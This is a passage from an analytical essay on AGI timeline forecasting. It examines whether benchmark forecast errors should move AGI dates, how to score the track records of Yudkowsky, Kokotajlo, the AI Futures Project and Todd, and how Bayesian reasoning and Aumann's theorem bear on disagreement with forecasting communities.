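Yudkowsky also wondered what Metaculus forecasters would predict if asked what their community's forecast would be in three years. That would be a fair test if the question were about a probability. The organiser could ask members what probability of AGI before 2035 they expect the community to give, on average, in three years, counting it as 100% if AGI has arrived by then. If their answer were well above the probability they give today, they would have failed to account for news they already expect, and a critic could show the inconsistency without waiting for AGI.

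## What near-term accuracy says about distant dates

General forecasting panels have mostly expected AI's benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and critics infer that the same panels' dates for AGI are too late. This inference assumes that the forecasters used the same reasoning for both forecasts, that benchmark scores track progress towards AGI, and that the forecasters will keep making the error after they have seen it. If any of these assumptions is false, last year's scores are a weak reason to change a date decades away.

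### Whether the same reasoning produced both forecasts

Some forecasters use the same model for near-term predictions and distant dates, so an error in the near-term predictions also shifts the dates. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes a simple method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now and will be 20 when the automated coder arrives, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If measurements showed a doubling every four months instead, the wait would fall to 17 months.

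Survey respondents rarely have such a model. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores its tasks allow, and Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. Others started from an out-of-date score on SWE-bench Verified. Errors like these come from the details of one test and have no bearing on AGI. Still, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores.

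### Whether benchmarks track the milestone

Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about AGI by many years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of about 2031 for AGI. Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. The gap was even wider in an earlier debate, *AI Timelines*, which asked how long it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

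A higher bar on the same benchmark can't produce a gap of decades between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, requiring AGI to complete tasks a thousand times longer adds only ten doublings, which take less than six years. A forecaster whose date is decades later must expect the trend to slow, or think that something the benchmark leaves out will hold AI back.

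Erdil argues that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and prefers to extrapolate revenue. Erdil estimates that jobs that can be done from home pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. The chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at a constant percentage rate, but would take centuries if it grew by the same number of dollars each quarter. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling, but benchmark scores don't show which path is right.

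Measurements of AI's usefulness partly support this doubt about benchmarks. In a 2025 trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. Estimates have risen since, but they still differ widely. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, a later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast.

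Revenue is evidence on the other side. The AI Futures Project finds that AI company revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so measured ability and commercial value have risen together so far. Even the bullish respondents of 2025 greatly underestimated how fast revenue would grow. That is stronger evidence against Erdil's slowdown than any benchmark score. But by Erdil's own arithmetic, growth with no slowdown would still put full automation of remote work in about 2032 or 2033.

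### When the measuring instrument changes

A forecast can also look too slow because the test changed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Seven had scores on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon measure. On a logarithmic scale, the new scores rose 1.2 times as steeply as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who correctly predicted a 16-fold rise on the old version would therefore seem to have underestimated progress, because the new version would show a rise of about 28-fold.

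Costa also found that none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate of the computing power used to train them. Only seven of the 62 systems had both, so anyone who forecasts ability from computing power is fitting a curve to very few points. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 73% came from METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in its tasks or methods would affect most of the record.

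The audit covers a chosen sample, and the comparison of old and new scores is too small to be precise. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. Costa recommends that a dated forecast state which version of a test it uses, how it links old scores to new ones, how much computing power the model may use during the test, and how far its sources depend on one another. A critic who says that a community was too slow should meet the same standard.

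### Whether forecasters repeat the error

Some forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Cotra had done so before, and her January 2026 forecasts were out of date within weeks. Sarma and colleagues report that in Steinhardt's benchmark contests, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Other forecasters overcorrect. Epoch AI found that in the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

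Long-range forecasts also change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Someone who adjusts the 2023 date for the researchers' 2022 errors may be repeating a correction the researchers have already made.

### Whether accurate forecasters hold different long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If short-run accuracy showed who understands AI best, the most accurate participants might have shared a view of the distant future. Instead, trusting them would not push a reader towards either high or low estimates of risk. However, these estimates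 were about catastrophes, not the date of AGI.

The result is also weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates forecasting contests and finds that even 100 questions do not reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy. For example, two forecasters might answer questions whose true probability is 50%, with one always erring by 10 percentage points and the other always by 20, in random directions. The worse forecaster would get the better Brier score about one time in five over 38 questions, and about one time in eleven over 100. This much luck would hide a moderate correlation.

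In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored an average of 0.059 for their forecasts of AI benchmarks, and those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the two groups were equally good. People with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the scores don't favour 2030, the respondents' median date, over, say, 2036. This weakens the inference the AI Futures Project describes when it observes that the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks "would naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030. The scores are also little help in judging 2060, because 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040.

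The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open question whether forecasters who are well calibrated over a few years also tend to be well calibrated over longer periods. The question remains open. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

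### Weighing a fast view against a slow one

Bayes' rule shows how much a near-term result should change a long-term forecast. Take a reader who gives a 30% chance to a fast view of AI progress and 70% to a slow one. A benchmark result then comes in that the fast view had given a 60% chance and the slow view 40%. The reader's new probability for the fast view is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%.

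If the fast view implies an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and the slow view implies 15%, the reader's overall estimate rises from about 35% to 40%.

Only the ratio between the two views' predictions matters, as the table shows for the same reader.

| Chance the fast view gave the result | Chance the slow view gave it | New probability of the fast view |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
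| 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 5% | 1% | 68% |

If a result was equally likely under both views, it doesn't favor either one, however impressive it is. A result that was unlikely under both can still be strong evidence for one view if it was much less likely under the other.

Several results in a row add up quickly only if they are independent. Ten independent results like the one in the first row would raise the probability of the fast view from 30% to 96%. If all ten came from one fast year and were worth only two independent results, they would raise it to 49%.

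In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave AI's Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. A reader who had put 30% on the experts' view and 70% on the superforecasters' would now put 62% on the experts'. But that reader's probability of a "yes" on the Bostrom question would rise only from 3.4% to 5.9%, because even the experts gave it just 9%. Shifting weight between two forecasts can't produce a probability above the higher one. Someone who thinks both groups expected AGI too late needs separate evidence for a third view.

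### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful observations are those that the competing views predict differently. In a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be weak evidence that AI research was about to speed up, because many already expected such scores by 2027. They disagreed more about a harder test, in which a panel of experts would have to agree that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the study thought that if AI passed this test, a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

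Measuring the pace of AI research directly is more informative. Erdil expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development well before then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate favours the AI Futures Project's view but doesn't settle the matter, because the shortest timelines require the acceleration to keep growing.

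Revenue per chip is another measure to watch. Erdil put it at about $10,000 a year for each top-end AI chip in 2025, no higher than when ChatGPT appeared, and saw no reason for a dramatic rise before AI has automated the economy. A large rise before then would count against that view. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, because both sides expect ordinary benchmark scores to keep rising.

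Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also propose regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that accurate forecasters can get more weight. They warn that people may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones, and they call the weighting of long-range forecasts an open problem. The tournaments could partly test this if the same people answered both 6-month and 24-month questions, because organisers could check whether accuracy on the first predicts accuracy on the second. If the relationship weakened between 6 and 24 months, there would be little reason to rely on it over 20 years.

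### Why moving every date earlier is unsafe

A panel's error on a benchmark forecast does not determine how many years to move its AGI date. Suppose the panel expected AI to reach a benchmark score in 18 months and it took 12. Subtracting the same six months from the panel's AGI date would move it from the end of 2050 to the middle of that year, while cutting the remaining 24 years by the same third would move it to the end of 2042. The benchmark result gives no reason to prefer either correction.

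Shifting the whole distribution earlier also shifts its late tail, which partly represents the chance that current methods will never produce AGI. High scores on tests that AI was expected to pass anyway are only weak evidence against that possibility.

Economists treat forecasts at different ranges separately. Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, suggests that systematic optimism may explain why a British institute's long-range growth forecasts are weak, and that a correction specific to each range could improve them. Economists can test such a correction because the outcomes of many long-range growth forecasts are already known, but no AGI forecast has a known outcome yet.

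## How to read one forecaster's record

People who reject a community's AGI dates often cite what they got right in the past. Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus in 2022 set off a long argument over when past successes deserve any weight. He had mocked people who update in predictable directions and written after the Gato announcement that the news required no update. That May, the forum user Jotto999 replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was criticising people whose forecasts get scored while submitting none himself.

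### Four demands on a track record

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and claims credit each time the market falls. Jotto999 argues that forecasters who want credit must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree afterwards on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and selective memory.

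Yudkowsky had explained that he avoided attaching numbers because he thought naming particular years was bad for clear thinking, and because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He came closest to giving a date when he conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answers that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that nobody can know whether an intuition is any good without testing it.

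In the comments, Yudkowsky claimed one success. In April he had asked what Metaculus would predict its own forecast to be in three years, which implied that the forecast would move again, and a month later it did. But one commenter wrote that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. Another pointed out that the prediction was easy. Metaculus's date for general AI moved so much that this commenter gave an 80% chance that it would move five years closer at some point within three years.

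Kokotajlo separated two claims that people in the dispute had conflated. He believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but he did not claim a better track record, because most AGI questions had not resolved and he expected Metaculus to beat him on other topics. He also thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over himself or Yudkowsky. A forecaster without a track record can still be right about AGI, but has to support the claim with arguments, and a reader who can't assess those arguments gains little from hearing it.

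Yudkowsky did have a small track record. Commenters on the post mention that he bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, and that a public registry listed two bets he had lost and none he had won. In one of those bets he staked 1 against 20. He needed to win such bets only about one time in 21 to break even, so the loss is very weak evidence about his forecasting.

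Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more informative. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's view of the matter was better, so a reader who started at even odds would move to 67%. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise and would have preferred to bet on a more central disagreement, but the two never agreed on such a bet.

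### Judging old arguments with hindsight

The commenters had few scored forecasts to go on, so they turned to old arguments. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve suddenly enough for one small group to take over the world, and he later said that he had come off better. In his review, Christiano partly agreed. He judged that Yudkowsky had been much closer than Hanson on how fast AI would progress and on whether general methods would beat methods engineered for each field.

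Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers to a timeline of about 300 years. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, reported 5% progress on reasoning by analogy. In 2022, Christiano tried ten letter-pattern puzzles from that line of research on an OpenAI model, which got nine right.

On other points Yudkowsky did worse. By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars, and Christiano thought scale and engineering explained more of their progress than clever ideas did. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2, and expected teams of ten to keep pushing the frontier. Ten months later, GPT-4's list of contributors had almost 300 names. The commenter accepted this as evidence against that expectation, which was easy to check because it specified a team size.

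Who won the debate depends on how heavily a judge weighs each point. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's overall view had held up better than Hanson's, but also that the discussion supported Jotto999's demand for real predictions. A later attempt to score the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, mostly counts predictions that the debaters affirmed more than once, but warns that it may have missed major statements. Beating a 300-year timeline is easy, and doing so does not make Yudkowsky a better forecaster than Metaculus, whose dates were never that late.

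Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, collected examples that count against Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the 2008 debate he suggested that once an AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky trusted some arguments too much and failed to acknowledge his earlier misses. He concludes that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

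Garfinkel openly calls the examples of Yudkowsky's misses cherry-picked, and readers objected that such a list can't support the post's conclusion. Half the examples were over 15 years old, and Yudkowsky had disavowed his work from before 2003. Some argued that people with cleaner records mostly got them by never making a bold claim, and that much of the field had since moved towards Yudkowsky's position. Garfinkel later conceded that the post should have explained the choice of examples and defended its advice on deference, but maintained that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is, because overconfidence can also lead someone to take an idea seriously early.

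Both sides can be right, because originality and calibration are different skills. Someone may notice possibilities that others overlook and still give them probabilities that are too high. A dispute over dates is about probabilities, so the misses of 1999 and 2001 count a little against Yudkowsky. In both cases he expected a world-changing technology far too early.

### How overconfidence passes for insight

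A crowd can keep moving towards a critic's position even when the critic is overconfident, so the movement doesn't prove the critic right. Lewis gives an example with ten questions on which a perfectly calibrated crowd says 90% and an overconfident forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the forecaster is closer to the truth than the crowd on nine of the ten questions. If news arrives gradually, the crowd also moves towards the forecaster's position on those nine.

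The overconfident forecaster still has the worse score. The forecaster's squared error is 0.0001 on each of the nine successes, compared with 0.01 for the crowd, which adds up to a gain of about 0.09. On the one failure, the forecaster's squared error is 0.98 and the crowd's is 0.81, a loss of 0.17. Lewis gives average Brier scores of 0.196 for the forecaster and 0.180 for the crowd, which are double the scores under the definition used so far because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no". The logarithmic score would show a wider gap.

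The failure can take a while to turn up. The first five events will all happen 59% of the time, and all ten will happen 35% of the time. In those cases the overconfident forecaster has a better score and a more compelling story.

Correct predictions of extreme outcomes deserve even more suspicion. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. People who weigh all the evidence seldom forecast extremes, because the evidence seldom justifies it, so extreme forecasts come disproportionately from people who overreact to what they see.

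Suppose that 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless. When an extreme outcome is coming, 5% of the careful forecasters predict it, which is four people. The reckless ones predict extreme outcomes half the time regardless of what is coming, so ten of them predict this one too. Of the 14 forecasters who were right, ten are reckless. A correct extreme prediction therefore raises the probability that a forecaster is reckless from 20% to 71%.

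To judge someone who got an extreme forecast right, a reader can check how often the same person predicted extremes that never came. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but a reader would need to see the rest of his predictions to know how much to trust the next one.

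### How many questions it takes

A good forecaster needs a surprisingly long record to stand out from a crowd that is only slightly worse. Suppose every question in a set truly has a 70% chance of a "yes". The forecaster says 70% each time and the crowd says 60%. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster gains on the crowd by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 when the answer is yes, and loses by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 when it is no. The average gain per question is

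0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 ≈ 0.0216,

and its standard deviation is

(0.154 + 0.288) × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.2025.

After n questions, the forecaster's expected lead is 0.0216n, with a standard error of 0.2025√n. After ten questions, the crowd is ahead 35% of the time. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when √n = 2 × 0.2025 / 0.0216, or about 18.7, which is about 350 questions. Even then, the actual lead will be below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of a lead that large, the forecaster needs about 700 questions.

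The number falls quickly as the disagreement grows.

| Crowd's forecast, when the truth is 70% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1,400 |
| 60% | about 350 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 40% | about 40 |

This assumes the questions are independent, which AI questions rarely are. By the formula given earlier for related questions, if the correlation between results is 0.01, any number of questions provides at most as much evidence as 100 independent ones. A forecaster with an edge of ten percentage points could then never prove it from questions about a single period.

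Hardly any individual has a long enough record. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, is unusually diligent about grading its forecasts. It has graded 69 since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts are checkable and made in advance, but they don't include probabilities, so the 48% hit rate can't be scored. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, and poor if each had an 80% chance.

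Short records are better for identifying bad forecasters than good ones. Someone whose 99% forecasts are calibrated will get two or more out of ten wrong only about 0.4% of the time, so two misses are strong evidence that the forecaster is overconfident. But ten questions are too few to show that a forecaster who says 70% is better than a crowd that says 60%, whatever the results.

### Scoring a scenario, a mode and a median

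Many well-known AI forecasts give a single year or a story instead of a list of probabilities, and the test has to fit the form. An analyst can test a large set of medians by checking whether about half of the outcomes came later than forecast. A mode, the most likely year, needs a different standard because it will usually be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. This forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027, so a later arrival would not by itself show that the forecast was bad. The fair test is whether events happen in their modal years about as often as the forecaster said they would.

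If a scenario contains 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%, and a well-calibrated author expects four to fail. Critics who reject the scenario because of one error and admirers who cite three successes are both judging the whole scenario by a few of its claims. The analyst should list the claims before checking them, and score each one separately.

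Scenarios also tend to place events too early if the author builds them by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. A step can take much longer than expected but not much less time, so a series of steps usually takes longer than the sum of their most likely times. Suppose a milestone requires four consecutive steps, each of which most likely takes six months but takes a year on average. A scenario that gives each step its most likely time reaches the milestone in two years. With a gamma distribution, a typical one for such delays, the most likely total is three and a half years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again, so this method may have placed events earlier than they intended.

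### The AI Futures Project's two scenarios

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation rests on a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted five years of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", then lists exceptions. The 2021 post expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise. The first two predictions were too slow and the third was too fast, so the errors suggest no consistent bias.

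The post is still strong evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading, because he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. But the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nobody can calculate a score for a story without probabilities, either. The first scenario's success also only partly supports the second. Kokotajlo himself considers *AI 2027* more speculative, because the 2021 post extrapolated fairly ordinary growth, while *AI 2027* describes what happens after AI starts to speed up its own development.

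The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* by its pace, where 100% means that a quantity has moved as fast as the scenario said and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, based on an average over categories. The average over individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70–90% in August.

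The average hides misses in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then, according to Todd. The biggest error in the other direction was on public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey the group had chosen. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the group concludes that this has probably not happened. The grades are candid, but the forecasters chose the categories and weights themselves and have since changed them. For example, they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the August evaluation because those predictions were old.

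Progress at 75% of the pace in AI 2027 does not make the scenario a failure, because it was set in its authors' most likely year. AI 2027 reaches AGI roughly two and a half years after its publication in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. At a constant pace, those medians correspond to about 77% and 40% of the scenario's speed, so measured progress has been close to what Kokotajlo's median implied and well ahead of what Lifland's did.

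### Six years of revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs both men's median dates for AGI. The early entries are rough because some are based on forecasts of other milestones.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
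| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that when one person's date moves, the movement can't come from a change in who is forecasting. Kokotajlo's median moved 40 years closer between 2018 and late 2020, and has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. Lifland's moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted short timelines, on the theory that people who work on AI safety are biased towards them, but dropped much of that discount after underestimating scores on MATH and MMLU. If AGI arrives by about 2030, Kokotajlo will have been right some years before Lifland and most of Metaculus, which would be an impressive result, but on only one question.

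Press coverage made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were. Several articles compared the old mode, 2027, with the date the group's new model gave at its median settings, and *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, the end of 2030. His median had moved by only about two and a half years, but comparing the old mode with the new median makes the delay look like more than three.

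The dates then started moving earlier instead of later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They cited a faster trend in METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

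Revisions in both directions are a good sign in a forecaster, since someone defending a fixed position would find reasons to move only one way, but they are not evidence of accuracy. Kokotajlo's changed requirement also shows how much these dates depend on judgment, because an impressive model changed his estimate of what AI must be able to do to reach the milestone, as well as how fast it is progressing.

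### A surprise for the fastest model

The group's hardest test so far came in November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

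Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with adding 80% of the excess to 1 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also estimated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though most other measurements had lagged behind it.

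The severity of this miss depends on METR's number. The same calculation with the all-company figure of 1.4 gives a speed-up of about 1.3, which was less unlikely under the model. Outsiders can't easily check which figure is better because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A group that forecasts dozens of quantities will also see a few 4% events by chance. But the effect of AI on AI research is central to this model, so this miss matters more than one on a peripheral quantity would.

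The miss strengthens the case that general panels are too slow, since even the most bullish forecasters were too slow on this quantity. It gives less support to the group's new date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. One of the methods behind that date keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. That median therefore comes from simulated futures that the model's builders had considered very unlikely. They explored several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusion. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on those simulated futures, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

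The group's forecasts have missed in both directions, so a reader can't correct for the errors by shifting every forecast the same way. *AI 2027* was too fast on most quantities but too slow on revenue, and the August 2026 model was too slow on the acceleration of research. The group's record is a reason to take its models seriously, but to use wider ranges than they produce. Lifland already made this kind of adjustment in 2025, setting a median for superhuman coding about a year later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in it. By August 2026, Lifland judged that the later date looked more accurate.

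### Todd's own forecasts

Todd claims that almost everyone, Todd included, underestimated AI. Todd's March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 made informal projections, of which Todd counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP's panel and made formal forecasts with ranges.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% |
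| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high, but within range |

Todd counts three forecasts as within range and two as misses, both much too slow. Two misses in five would be about right for ranges meant to contain the outcome half the time. If the ranges were meant to contain it 90% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time. The three forecasts that Todd counts as within range were still open in October, so they could still become misses.

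The record meets most of Jotto999's demands. The formal forecasts were numerical, clearly worded and made in advance, and Todd publishes the failures along with an explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one later. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since.

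The record contains too few forecasts. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, in a period when AI beat nearly everyone's expectations. Anyone who had assumed somewhat faster progress in general would have done equally well, so the results don't show whether Todd knew something specific that the panel didn't.

Todd's advantage does not seem to have extended to mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027, and it did so in September 2026. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies about 13% by December 2027 if the probability is spread evenly over the years. The panel's question was easier to satisfy, since it also counted substantial help from AI, but Todd probably expected this milestone no earlier than the panel did, and possibly later. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard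 problems with known answers and having new ideas, which was an error about how AI works rather than about the speed of a trend.

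## Which reasons for disagreeing hold up

One forecaster's record is usually too short to settle a dispute over dates, so a reader also has to judge the forecaster's reasons. A dissenter needs a reason because the community's forecast is itself evidence. Hundreds of people considered the question and arrived at a date, and anyone who sees that date without changing their own estimate is implying that they learned nothing from it.

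### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they started from the same prior (their probabilities before any evidence), both update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. They don't have to share their evidence.

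The proof starts with the set of all situations that fit what is common knowledge between the two people. This set splits completely into groups according to what the first person has privately learned. The first person's probability for the event is p in every group, so the event's probability over the whole set is also p. The set also splits completely according to what the second person has privately learned. The second person's probability is q in every one of these groups, so the probability over the whole set is also q. The event can have only one probability over the same set, so p = q.

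Reaching agreement in this sense can move forecasters outside the range of their initial estimates. In the earlier coin example, two forecasters who had each seen a different toss land heads would both announce 2/3. Each could then infer that the other had also seen heads, and both would move to 4/5, whereas averaging their estimates would leave them at 2/3.

Disputes with a forecasting community rarely meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem, because most of the community has never heard the dissenter's forecast. The disagreement can therefore be rational if the dissenter has evidence that the community lacks. If the community has heard all of that evidence and still disagrees, either someone is reasoning badly or the two sides started from different priors.

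Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that different priors are a poor reason for disagreeing. Priors come from sources such as genes, upbringing or schooling. Suppose one person's upbringing left them expecting fast technological change and another's left them expecting slow change, and both accept that neither upbringing had any connection with when AGI will arrive. Each should then see that they could as easily have had the other's prior, so neither has grounds for keeping their own. To keep it, a person must believe that it came from a more reliable source. An obvious objection is that nobody has beliefs from before their priors with which to judge the source. Even so, it is fair to ask forecasters who attribute their disagreement to different priors where those priors came from.

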